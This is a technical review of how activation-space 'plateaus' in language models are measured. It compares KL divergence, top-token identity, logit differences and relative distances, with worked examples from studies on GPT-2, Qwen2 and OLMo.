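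The correction weakens the earlier result but doesn't fully explain it. Both original directions involved subtracting a, so the subtraction can't make one more effective than the other unless it interacts with the target. A push along t − a may differ because it can reach another real activation with its own prediction, while a push along x₁ − x₂ doesn't lead to one. Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight pushes, but Heimersheim and Mendel saw the difference with both straight pushes and rotations. A rotation uses only the part of the direction perpendicular to a, so subtracting a from the target doesn't change the path.

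The size of the problem also depends on the metric. Lee's post reports that at layer 2, closer to where Heimersheim and Mendel worked, subtracting the original still made a difference in KL but made only a minimal difference in last-layer L2 distance.

This correction weakens the plateau comparison less. The comparison used directions of the form t − a for both real and artificial starting points, so some of the starting activation was subtracted in both groups. If losing real content disturbs the model more than losing artificial content, the flaw would have made the plateaus around real activations look shorter than they are.

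Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later revived the idea of special directions with a stricter control. They averaged the differences between randomly paired real activations, which gives directions that statistically resemble their feature directions but reflect no shared concept. They measured an exponent that equals 2 when single directions have no advantage over mixtures. It averaged 2.05 for the controls and 2.42 for directions built from matched sentences. This claim differs from the 2024 one because it concerns how directions combine, but its baseline is much better.

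### How the baseline changed the reading of autoencoder errors

The improved baseline had a second use. Wes Gurnee had replaced GPT-2's activations with their sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and found that KL rose much more than when he moved the activations the same distance in a random direction. He called the reconstruction errors pathological, and they looked like a serious defect in sparse autoencoders.

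The random directions in that comparison were drawn uniformly from all possible directions, and such directions have little effect on GPT-2. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the analysis and confirmed the gap. When they replaced the uniformly drawn directions with their new ones, most of the gap closed. At layer 6, the reconstructions produced nearly the same KL as the new baseline. At other layers they matched it less closely, with KL sometimes above the baseline and sometimes below it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later summarised this as the effect disappearing, which slightly overstates the layer-by-layer results.

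A KL value alone doesn't show whether an error has a large effect for its length. The same reconstructions were judged pathological with one comparison direction and ordinary with another.

Lee and Heimersheim also studied autoencoders trained "end to end", meaning trained to directly minimise the KL between the model's original output and its output after the replacement. Their reconstructions lie further from the original activation than those of ordinary autoencoders, yet produce much less KL. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the reconstruction errors to greater lengths, KL stayed low until a length of about 50, then rose sharply. This long plateau may partly result from training on KL itself. Lee's post gives some support for this explanation. In KL, the ranking of these autoencoders by sparsity reversed between short and long pushes, but for one of the two end-to-end types the reversal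 disappeared in L2 distance. Lee suspected that the KL-based training objective caused the reversal.

These curves are averages over two million positions, so they would rise gradually even if each position's plateau ended sharply at a different length. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that the mean may hide the shape of the individual curves, and they found the pattern less clear-cut in those they inspected.

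### Would any competent model have plateaus?

Lawrence Chan objected in a comment that Heimersheim and Mendel's two main results would follow without superposition, and he had a separate argument for each.

Correct behaviour on normal text would explain the plateaus around real activations. Chan's example is a multiple-choice exam question preceded by five solved examples. Choosing a different five would change the model's activations slightly but not the right answer, so a model that answers correctly must tolerate such changes. Training does not require the same tolerance around an artificial vector that no text produces. If the model also stores features as directions, that would explain the result on directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that the model reads, so a random push hardly changes what it reads.

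Heimersheim conceded the point about superposition, but he didn't accept correct behaviour as an explanation, since it leaves open how the model manages to be insensitive. He listed three possibilities, in increasing order of probability:

1. The push changes the log-probabilities, but the answer stays the same because the leading token was far ahead.
2. The push changes the late activations, but the final conversion into probabilities hides the change.
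3. The intermediate layers shrink the push when it starts from a normal activation.

Heimersheim set the first possibility aside because he didn't think KL would behave that way. The table of initial confidence suggests that it partly would. A leading token at 0.99 can lose 2.7 logits of its lead before KL reaches 0.1, while the log-probabilities of its rivals change a great deal. The better argument against the first two possibilities is the one he gave for the third. Late-layer L2 distance also stays low around real activations, and only a change somewhere before the softmax can produce that.

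Chan's objection therefore counts against treating plateaus as evidence for superposition, but his account still predicts that plateaus exist. It also fits Heimersheim's third possibility.

A year later, Shinkle and Heimersheim partly explained how the layers produce plateaus. They interpolated between prompts in GPT-2 Large while holding the output of every feed-forward block fixed at its average over the path, and the plateaus vanished. Doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without the usual rescaling steps. The flat start of KL divergence cannot explain these results, because they were measured with relative distance.

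## The identity of the most probable next token

The simplest output metric scores a perturbed run 0 if its most probable next token is the same as in the unperturbed run and 1 if it is different. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token, a score of 1 means that a reader would see a different next token. None of the four main plateau studies relies on this metric, but it has the simplest geometry of all the metrics.

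### A step function in any network

On a path from one top token to another, the response curve stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. This happens in every network, including one with random weights. In the constant-speed version of the two-token example, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.75, although the final state moves evenly throughout. The flatness and the sharp edge therefore give no information about the network beyond the position of the edge.

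The softmax can't shift that position, because it preserves the order of the logits. The experimenter also doesn't need to choose a threshold. Nonaka's definition of a plateau depends on a radius r, but when scores can only be 0 or 1, every r between those values gives the same plateau.

### Regions of the final state

Let h be the final state after any rescaling, and let w_a be the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token a. The logit of a is w_a · h, plus a constant c_a in some models. Token a is at least level with token b wherever

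(w_a − w_b) · h + c_a − c_b ≥ 0.

The states that satisfy this condition form a half-space, bounded by a flat surface where the two tokens tie. Token a is the top token wherever it satisfies the condition for every other token, so its region is the overlap of many such half-spaces. This region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because logits change linearly along the line. If a's logit is higher than b's at both ends, it is also higher everywhere in between. So when the final state moves in a straight line, a token that stops being the top token can't become the top token again.

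Mabrok calls these cells Voronoi regions. In a true Voronoi diagram, each cell contains the points closer to its own centre than to any other centre. Token regions fit that description, with the unembedding vectors as centres, if the logits have no added constants and all the vectors have the same length. Otherwise, a token with a long vector has an advantage, and some tokens may have no region. For example, if there are no constants and one token's vector is an average of several others, its logit is the same average of their logits and can never exceed the largest.

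The distance to a tie follows from the same condition. Suppose that a leads b by a logit difference of m. Moving h straight towards the tie by a distance d reduces the lead by d‖w_a − w_b‖, so

distance to the tie = m / ‖w_a − w_b‖.

The distance to the nearest edge of the region is the smallest of these distances over all rivals, and the token across that edge isn't always the runner-up. If the runner-up trails the leader by 2 and their vectors differ by a length of 4, they tie at a distance of 0.5. A third token that trails by 3 but whose vector differs from the leader's by a length of 10 ties at a distance of only 0.3. The margin is therefore an imperfect guide to distance, because it doesn't account for how far apart the unembedding vectors are.

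A push in any other direction must be longer to reach the same tie. In a final state with 896 entries, as in Qwen2-0.5B, a random direction typically has only about a thirtieth of its length along any given direction. A random push would therefore need to be about thirty times as long as the most direct push to reach a particular tie, though it might reach a tie with a different token first.

### The regions at an early layer

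At an early layer, token a's region contains every activation that the remaining layers map into a's region of final states. The early region would also be convex if those layers were linear, but they aren't, so it may not be.

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the activation at an early layer is a single number x, and the remaining layers compute |x|, which a small feed-forward block can do. Suppose also that token a is most probable when |x| < 1 and token b is most probable when |x| > 1. The region where b is most probable then has two separate pieces, one below −1 and one above 1. A path from −2 to 2 starts and ends in b's region but crosses a's region in between.

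An interpolation between two prompts with the same top token can thus cross two boundaries. Conversely, two plateaus with quite different next-token distributions merge into one under this metric if they have the same top token and it doesn't change along the path between them.

At an early layer, the distance formula uses the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation in place of w_a − w_b. The result is only a linear estimate, and it is badly wrong on a real plateau. If the layers suppress small pushes, the gradient at the base activation is close to zero, so the estimated distance is very large. In the two-token example with a jump, extrapolating from the initial slope puts the change of top token at about t = 826, but the change occurs at t = 0.555.

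### Near ties and large changes that go unrecorded

A change of top token can accompany a tiny change in the prediction, and a large change in the prediction can leave the top token the same. Two pushes in a two-token model illustrate this:

| | Near tie | Confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the leader before the push | 0.506 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the same token after the push | 0.494 | 0.51 |
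| Fall in logit difference | 0.05 | 4.56 |
| KL divergence | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| Top-token score | 1 | 0 |

The confident prediction has lost 99% of its lead, and its KL is about 2,000 times that of the near tie. It would already have crossed the KL threshold of 0.5 that Heimersheim and Mendel used. Under the top-token metric, this entire drop is part of the plateau because the most probable token has not changed.

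When two tokens are nearly tied for most probable, rounding differences alone can change which one ranks first. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran sequences through Qwen2.5-0.5B one at a time and then in batches of 32. The computation is mathematically identical, but the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions, while rerunning the sequences one at a time changed nothing. All 62 were among the 1,405 positions where the margin had been below 0.05.

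The rounding depends on the number format. On one type of graphics processor, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 45 changes with float16, 320 with the coarser bfloat16 and none with 32-bit numbers. In a plateau experiment, the top token could change at α = 0, before any perturbation, if the experimenter runs the base prompt alone but the interpolation steps as a batch. Using 32-bit numbers, or the same batch size throughout, should largely prevent this.

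*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a study of the effect of number formats, states that the most probable token changes exactly when another token's logit gains more on the top logit than it trailed by. Whether this happened depended mainly on the margin between the top two logits, and the size of the error accumulated in the hidden layers predicted it poorly. The typical error per logit was about 0.026, too small to make a third token the most probable if its logit trailed the runner-up's by much more than 0.1.

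The same condition applies to deliberate pushes, so the starting margin affects the width of a top-token plateau much as initial confidence affects the width of a KL plateau. A fair comparison of real and artificial base activations with this metric must match their margins.

### How many states lie near a tie

How much these problems matter depends on how common small margins are. To measure this, Mabrok introduced the expressibility gap, the set of states whose margin is below a chosen value ε. The name reflects the idea that these states lie between tokens, so no single token expresses them well. Whether a token's region is also a region of meaning is a separate question.

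Mabrok assumes that the hidden states lie on a smooth surface of much lower dimension than the space around it, and proves that the gap's share of this surface grows in proportion to ε when ε is small. This is because states with margins below ε form a thin strip along each boundary. The strip's width is about ε divided by the rate at which the margin increases with distance from the boundary, so doubling ε doubles the strip's width and area.

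To test the prediction, Mabrok measured margins on encyclopedia text in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On a plot with logarithmic axes, proportional growth gives a line of slope 1. The fitted slopes ranged from 0.87 to 1.12, so growth was close to linear in every model. Between 39% and 51% of positions had margins below 0.5.

This is good evidence about how common near ties are, but weak evidence for the theory of a smooth surface. Any collection of margins with a roughly constant, nonzero density near zero would give a slope near 1, whatever the shape of the space they came from. Mabrok also estimated the gap by counting positions in text, which measures a share of the surface only if text covers it evenly.

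The margin counts that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty published for Qwen2.5-0.5B allow an independent check:

| Margin below | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.9% |
| 0.25 | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 31.8% |
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 75.0% |

Between margins of 0.05 and 0.5, these shares correspond to a slope of about 0.87, at the bottom of Mabrok's range. The share grows more slowly at larger margins because it can't exceed 100%. The smallest margins are about as common in Qwen as in Mabrok's models, where 5% of positions had margins below 0.04 to 0.06. Mabrok suggests that this figure hardly varies with model size because some positions in natural language are truly ambiguous, and the Qwen counts are consistent with this explanation.

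Larger margins are much more common in Qwen than in Mabrok's models. A quarter of Qwen's positions have margins of at least 2, whereas at least 95% of positions in each of Mabrok's models have margins below 1.8. The model, the text or the way of computing margins could explain this difference, so Mabrok's figure of 39% to 51% may not hold for other models.

The near-linear growth also affects curves averaged over many prompts. The average top-token score is the share of prompts whose top token has changed. Suppose a small push changes each margin by an amount proportional to the push's length. Only prompts with margins smaller than that amount can change, and their number also grows in proportion to the push's length. The averaged curve then rises steadily from the start, even though each prompt's curve is flat until it jumps. Averaged KL starts flat in any smooth network, so a long flat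 start in the averaged top-token score would be better evidence that the layers suppress small pushes.

Felicio used the same reasoning to explain why compressed models with similar changes in probability can differ in how often their top token changes. The measure of change was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. For a given total variation, the top token changed more often when more positions had margins below 1. A straight line fitted this relationship closely across 45 reference cases with model-generated text (correlation 0.991). Cases with natural text fell well below the line, so the share of small margins isn't the only influence.

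### The Token Constraint Bound

The distance to a tie measures how far the final state can move before the top token changes. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different measure of stability, the Token Constraint Bound. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *How Stable Is the Next Token?* Its abstract describes the bound as the largest perturbation a model can withstand before its "dominant next-token prediction significantly changes", but the formula bounds a different quantity and doesn't guarantee that the top token stays the same.

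The derivation starts from the list of next-token probabilities, treated as a vector p. Let μ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ be the average unembedding vector, weighted by probability. When h changes slightly, the probability of token i changes at the rate pᵢ(wᵢ − μ). Stacking these rates as rows gives the Jacobian of the probabilities, and the square root of the sum of its squared entries is its Frobenius norm. To first order, the Euclidean length of the change in p is at most this norm times the length of the push. If the experimenter tolerates a change of length τ, the permitted push is

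Token Constraint Bound = τ / √(Σᵢ pᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖²).

The bound limits the change in the whole probability vector, and only as far as the linear approximation holds. It does not guarantee that the top token stays the same. At the near tie in the earlier table, the top token changes when p moves by only 0.018, so any tolerance above 0.018 permits the change.

Liu and colleagues set τ to 1 in all their experiments. This is a very loose tolerance, because the distance between two probability vectors can't exceed √2 (about 1.41). Since τ multiplies every bound by the same factor, it doesn't affect which states rank as more stable, but it does affect how much change each bound permits.

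A small invented model makes this concrete. Let there be 100 tokens whose unembedding vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The table compares three states:

| Next-token distribution | Margin | Distance to a tie | Token Constraint Bound (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% on each of 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.007 | 10.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens | 2.20 | 1.55 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 on two tokens | 4.60 | 3.25 | 50.5 |

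The undecided state is by far the least stable when measured by distance to a tie, but the Token Constraint Bound makes it more stable than the state with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The bound permits a push of length 10 from the undecided state. A push of that length straight along one token's vector raises the token's probability from about 1% to more than 99%, but the probability vector moves by only 0.99, which is within the tolerance.

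The bound is large when the model is undecided because the formula squares the probabilities. When the model spreads its probability over many tokens, each pᵢ² is tiny, and a small push moves only a little probability at each token. The trace of the Fisher matrix behind KL contains the same squared distances but weights them by pᵢ, so it doesn't shrink in this way. For very confident predictions, a larger margin gives a larger bound because the other tokens' probabilities fall roughly exponentially as their logits drop further below the top token's.

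Liu and colleagues tested both patterns with Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. They measured how widely the model spreads its probability by the effective vocabulary size, 1/Σpᵢ², which equals n when n tokens are equally probable. The correlations of the Token Constraint Bound with this measure and with the margin were:

| Prompts | Effective vocabulary size | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 309 diverse prompts | 0.95 | −0.40 |
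| 360 prompts with confident predictions | 0.08 | 0.62 |

On the diverse prompts, states with larger margins tended to have smaller bounds, so the two measures of stability tended to rank the states in opposite order. On the confident prompts, the two mostly agreed. The negative correlation on the diverse prompts seems to arise mainly because undecided predictions have both small margins and large effective vocabularies. A larger margin probably doesn't lower the bound itself. Margin and effective vocabulary size had a correlation of −0.41 on these prompts, and multiplying this by 0.95 gives −0.39, almost exactly the correlation between margin and bound.

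The margin and the bound can still move in opposite directions for individual confident predictions. In one example, Liu and colleagues took an arithmetic word problem about trimming branches and added a misleading remark about working seven days a week and an instruction to reason step by step. The margin fell from 3.25 to 2.09, while the bound rose from 8.2 to 10.95. The model's answer also changed from correct to wrong, so neither number measures correctness.

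The geometry of the unembedding vectors affects both notions in the same direction. Liu and colleagues held the probabilities fixed and moved the vectors of the ten strongest rival tokens either halfway towards the top token's vector or the same distance away from it. For 90% of prompts, the bound rose when the vectors moved closer and fell when they moved away. The distance to a tie with any of those rivals would change in the same direction as the bound, because the margin stays fixed while ‖w_a − w_b‖ shrinks or grows.

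The disagreement on diverse prompts matters more for a plateau experiment. An experimenter who used the Token Constraint Bound to find base activations with wide top-token plateaus would tend to select predictions in which no token is clearly the most probable, and the top token in these predictions is often the easiest to change.

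## Logit differences and distances before the softmax

An experimenter can compare two runs before the softmax, usually by measuring the logit difference between two chosen tokens, the Euclidean distance between the full logit vectors, or the Euclidean distance between the final states. These measures do not level off merely because the model is nearly certain, and they can change while the top token stays the same. But a logit difference covers only two tokens, and a distance can grow through changes that do not affect the prediction.

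### Changes that probabilities hide

When a token's probability is close to 1, large changes in logits barely alter it. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama-2, raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to its log-probability but requires increasing its logit by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed.

The logit difference has no such ceiling, although anyone could compute it from the next-token distribution. The softmax divides both tokens' exponentials by the same sum, so the sum cancels and

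z_a − z_b = ln(p_a/p_b).

A difference of 3.5, for example, means that a is about 33 times as probable as b. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports this average difference for a task in which a model completes a sentence with one of two names. The paper scores each patch by the fraction of the difference it removes and by the share of predictions it flips, and argues that the fraction better reflects how well a patch worked. A patch that lowered every difference from 3.5 to 0.5 would remove 86% of the difference without flipping any predictions.

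The choice of metric can change a conclusion even when the runs are identical. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, to find where the model recalls facts. They attributed more of the effect to the last token of the subject's name when they measured it with probability than with logit difference. Their ratio for the strength of the effect at that token was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference when they corrupted the prompt by swapping tokens, and 1.74 and 0.77 when they corrupted it with random noise.

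Distances also avoid KL's flat start, because they grow in proportion to a small push. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports this proportionality for small changes to a single token's vector inside a language model. The size of the change at a later layer grew as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where an exponent of 1 means exact proportion. For the smallest changes, rounding in the 16-bit number format produced a constant floor of about 0.0005. A distance curve should therefore start rising as soon as the push is large enough to measure. If the curve looks flat, the model is less sensitive there than further along the path.

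### Changes that the prediction ignores

A logit difference can stay the same even when the prediction changes completely. Suppose tokens a, b and c have logits 5, 2 and 0, so that a has a probability of about 95%. If a push raises c's logit to 12 and leaves the others unchanged, c becomes 99.9% probable, but the logit difference between a and b is still 3. *Forbidden Facts* instead describes log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which compare one token with all the others together. In this example, a's log-odds fall from 2.9 to −7.0. Log-odds have no ceiling either, and the experimenter doesn't need to choose a second token for comparison in advance.

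A distance over all the logits includes every token, but it also counts a uniform shift. Adding m to each of V logits produces a distance of m√V without changing any probability. With the 151,936 logits of Qwen2-0.5B, a shift of 0.1 produces a distance of 39. Raising a single logit by 10 produces a distance of 10, although it could raise a token's probability from 0.01% to about 69%. Subtracting each run's average logit before taking the distance removes the shift exactly.

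Some directions in the final state hardly affect any logit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B whose output lies mostly along such directions. These neurons still influence the prediction because they change the length of the final state, and the model then rescales the whole state.

In a simplified model, the logits depend only on the first entry of the final state, which starts at (3, 0). If a neuron adds 4 to the second entry, the state moves a distance of 4 and its length grows from 3 to 5. This alone changes no logit, but rescaling the state back to length 3 shrinks the first entry to 1.8, so every logit difference falls by 40%. The model becomes less confident, but the top token stays the same.

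*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models from which researchers had removed LayerNorm, the step that rescales activations. In those models, fixing the three strongest of these confidence neurons at their average output had almost no effect on prediction error. The distance between final states in such a model could grow along these directions while the next-token distribution stays the same.

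In an ordinary model, the distance also depends on whether it is measured before or after the final rescaling. Janiak and colleagues measured it directly after the last layer, so a change in the vector's length affects the distance. Heimersheim and Mendel list both options for their L2 distance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured it one layer earlier because they regard the last layer as atypical.

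### Stable regions in Qwen2 and OLMo

The broadest measurements of plateaus across model sizes use the distance between final states. With F(X) now standing for the final state after inserting X, Janiak and colleagues computed, at each position α on the line from A to B,

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

and divided it by its value at α = 1. They applied this to their 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages in five models, OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion.

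The curves became sharper with model size in both families. Janiak and colleagues measured sharpness by taking the steepest slope of each pair's curve and reporting the median. This measure doesn't depend on where along the path the jump occurs. A straight diagonal has a slope of 1 everywhere, and a curve that made its whole jump between two adjacent positions out of the 50 would reach a slope of 49. In Qwen2-0.5B, the steepest slopes ranged from below 1.2 to above 10.

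Size and depth mostly increase together in these models. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, so extra layers could explain some of the sharpening. The two larger Qwen2 models both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain a difference between them.

Training has a similar effect. The curves were close to straight in randomly initialised OLMo models and grew steeper as training went on, with the smaller model levelling off earlier. KL would start flat even in the untrained models, but the distance curves don't, so neither the metric nor the architecture automatically produces a plateau in distance.

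*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) suggests why untrained models behave this way. At initialisation, the Jacobians of all layers after the first were nearly symmetric, with eigenvalues close to 1. Each of these layers therefore left small changes almost unaltered, so evenly spaced points on a path would stay roughly evenly spaced.

During training, a model could develop more regions, or the boundaries between existing regions could become narrower. To see which happens, Janiak and colleagues plotted a plane through three real activations in OLMo-7B at several stages of training. They coloured each point by how close its final state was to those of the three activations. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. Later, patches of solid colour appeared and the transitions between them narrowed, and in a few planes a region seemed to split. Both processes may contribute,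 but a handful of planes aren't enough to measure how much each does.

When Janiak and colleagues patched Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still rose steeply around the middle. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, but they rotated activations and measured at the second-to-last layer. Either choice, or a difference between Gemma versions, could explain the discrepancy.

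A distance between final states could in principle jump without a matching change in the prediction. The logit differences that Janiak and colleagues plotted for three pairs are evidence against this, but all three plots come from Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest of their models.

The three pairs show that such agreement occurs, but they are too few to establish how common it is. Even if pairs were chosen at random and only 37% of them agreed, all three in a sample would agree about one time in twenty. These pairs weren't random, because Janiak and colleagues constructed them to be dissimilar. The check also leaves out the 1,000 unrelated pairs used for the results on size. Plotting the logit difference for those pairs would show whether the predictions sharpen as much as the distances do.

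### How plateaus build up across layers

A distance can compare activations at any layer, so experimenters can also use it to find where in the network a plateau forms. Shinkle and Heimersheim did this in GPT-2 Large using relative distance. They interpolated at an early layer and recorded the activations after each later layer. With every layer, the flat ends of the curve became flatter and the boundary became steeper.

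They then varied the layer at which they interpolated while always recording at the last layer. Interpolating at later layers gave weaker plateaus. To separate the effect of depth in the model from that of the number of layers between interpolation and recording, they also kept that number fixed and moved both points together. More intervening layers gave sharper plateaus throughout the model, though early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

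The weaker effect of late layers fits a measurement in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. Each layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, which comes from carrying the residual stream forward, plus a matrix for the layer's own computation. The size of the second matrix relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, so late layers pass on more of their input unaltered.

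Within each layer, the feed-forward block seems to cause the plateaus, since they vanished when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the feed-forward outputs at their averages but not when they froze attention. A frozen block adds the same vector at every interpolation step, so it can't contribute to the shape of the curve.

Attention could plausibly cause plateaus because it contains its own softmax. If the two ends of an interpolation direct attention to different earlier tokens, the attention weights can stay nearly constant for a while and then switch abruptly in the middle. The freezing experiment indicates that this isn't the main cause in GPT-2 Large. Finlayson and colleagues, who studied larger and newer models, also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward blocks.

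Freezing is a drastic intervention because the averaged output doesn't match the input at any particular step, and the mismatch carries over into later layers. The result shows that plateaus in these examples need the feed-forward outputs to vary, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from attention. Shinkle and Heimersheim mostly illustrate their findings with individual prompt pairs from one model.

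The plateaus in the version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm were only slightly less sharp than in the ordinary model, so plateaus don't require LayerNorm at inference. LayerNorm's role in ordinary models is harder to judge, because the LayerNorm-free version started as a normal GPT-2 Large, and other parts of the model may have come to replace LayerNorm's function during further training. In the ordinary model, activation vectors become shorter around the boundary. A change of fixed size rotates a short vector more than a long one, so LayerNorm could amplify changes there.

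### Sensitivity peaks that multiply

Shinkle and Heimersheim attribute the gradual build-up to the sensitivity of the feed-forward blocks. At each interpolation step, they computed the Frobenius norm of every block's Jacobian. The norm peaked near the plateau boundary in layer after layer. Inputs near the boundary therefore spread apart, while inputs elsewhere on the path end up close together. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of several layers in sequence is the product of their Jacobians, so modest peaks in the individual layers can combine into a large one.

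A one-dimensional example shows how quickly this can happen. Let every layer map a position x between 0 and 1 to

f(x) = x − 0.2 sin(2πx)/(2π).

The slope of f is 0.8 at both ends and 1.2 in the middle, so the curve for a single layer is close to a straight diagonal. The two ends and the midpoint stay where they are, and the slopes at those points multiply from layer to layer:

| Layers | Slope at either end | Slope in the middle | Output for an input of 0.4 |
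|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.2 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 38 | 0.015 |

After 20 layers, a point that started 40% of the way along the path is less than 2% of the way along it. The full stack has two wide plateaus with a steep boundary between them, although no single layer has a noticeable plateau.

The example assumes every layer is most sensitive at the same place, and it has only one dimension. In a real network, two sensitive layers amplify a change strongly only if the first sends it in a direction that the second also amplifies. The Frobenius norm combines all directions, including those the interpolation never takes. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that sensitivity along the path might be a better measure.

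They also found that the peaks were narrower in deeper layers. By the time the path reaches a deep layer, earlier layers have already moved most of its points towards the two ends. Only a few points remain near the boundary, which makes the peak look narrow when plotted against the original position. The narrower peaks therefore don't necessarily mean that deeper layers respond more selectively.

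Shinkle and Heimersheim counted how many feed-forward neurons switched between positive and non-positive output at each step, relative to the length of the step, and this count rose moderately at the plateau boundary. But neurons also switch inside plateaus. In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of sign changes among the last layer's gates between two prompts, while the distance curve typically showed a single boundary. One neuron switching is therefore a poor marker of where a plateau ends.

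### Plateaus that form before the output

The output softmax and the selection of a top token come after the last layer, so neither can affect earlier activations in the same forward pass. The layers between the interpolation and the recording must therefore have produced the plateaus that Shinkle and Heimersheim saw in intermediate layers.

Finlayson and colleagues found further evidence inside the network, without using an output metric. They rotated activations, passed them through a few middle layers, and measured how far the result moved per unit of rotation. On circles through two natural activations, this speed was low near each activation and high between them. They call the fast stretch a velocity barrier. Pairs of artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with matching statistics had no such barrier.

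Barrier height distinguished natural from synthetic pairs well in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. A randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair 94% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model. The speed at a single activation separated natural from synthetic activations poorly, because synthetic activations also lay in slow regions. In these middle layers, a flat region around one activation is therefore weaker evidence that natural activations are special than a barrier between two activations is.

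The softmax can still change a plateau's measured width. Suppose the position along the path passes through ten layers of the one-dimensional example, and the result determines how far the final state has moved along the line in the two-token example. The relative distance reaches half of its range at 0.50, the top token changes at about 0.55, and KL reaches half of its final value at about 0.58. The layers produce the plateau, and the choice of metric moves its end by up to 0.08. With one layer instead of ten, the boundary would be at 0.50 under relative distance and about 0.80 under KL. The choice of metric therefore matters most where the layers have sharpened the curve least, as in untrained models or when the interpolation starts only a few layers before the output.

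## How normalisation and thresholds place the boundary

After choosing a distance between outputs, an experimenter still has to choose a scale for it and a rule for where the plateau ends. In GPT-2, changing the rule can move the boundary further than switching from L2 distance to KL does.

### Two kinds of relative distance

On a path from activation A to activation B, let a be the distance of the current output from the output at A, and b its distance from the output at B. Let D be the distance between those two end outputs. Janiak and colleagues plot a one-sided relative distance,

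a / D,

while Shinkle and Heimersheim plot a two-sided one,

a / (a + b).

Both formulas start at 0 and end at 1. They agree while the output moves along the straight line between its two ends, because a + b then equals D. Where the output leaves that line, a + b exceeds D and the two-sided distance is smaller.

Suppose the end outputs are 10 apart and the output travels between them along a semicircle at constant speed:

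| Share of the path | a | b | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.83 | 9.24 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.33 | 5.00 | 8.66 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 9.24 | 3.83 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The one-sided distance reaches 0.5 a third of the way along the path, and the two-sided distance reaches it at the midpoint. The output never slows down, but near B it moves almost at right angles to the line from A, so its distance from A hardly changes. The one-sided curve therefore flattens towards the right, covering only 8% of its range in the last quarter of the path, which looks like the start of a plateau around B.

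Reversing the path moves the one-sided boundary from a third to two thirds on the original scale. The two-sided boundary does not move, because swapping a and b replaces the score with one minus the score.

The two-sided distance has a different weakness. It gives 0.5 to every output equally far from both ends, however far that is. If the ends are 10 apart and the output is 13 from each, the two-sided distance is 0.5 and the one-sided distance is 1.3. An output that moved while staying equally far from both ends would produce a flat stretch in the two-sided curve.

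A semicircle is a severe case. If the output makes only a quarter turn at constant length, the one-sided distance reaches 0.5 at 46% of the way instead of 50%. Neither study plots both distances for the same runs, so how far real output paths bend is unknown. Saved outputs would be enough to find out, because dividing the one-sided score by the two-sided score gives (a + b)/D, which is 1 on a straight path and larger on a detour.

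### What a 0-to-1 scale leaves out

Both formulas discard D. In the two-token model, the logit difference falls from 6 to −2 on the constant-speed path, which ends with a different top token and a KL of 2.1. On a much shorter path, where the logit difference falls from 6 to 5.9, the probability of the leading token goes from 99.75% to 99.73%, and KL ends at about 0.00001. Both relative distances produce the same diagonal for the two paths.

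A straight relative curve shows only that the output changes at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues find a nearly straight curve between the similar prompts "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and conclude that the two activations probably share a stable region. The prompts do share a plateau if D is small, but if D is large, the output changes substantially all along the path, so there is no plateau on it. Printing D next to each curve would show which case applies.

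A small D also magnifies noise. With 50 points on the path, a jump of 20% of D between neighbouring points counts as a slope of about 10, which is very steep for Qwen2-0.5B. If the two outputs were nearly identical, rounding error alone could produce such a jump.

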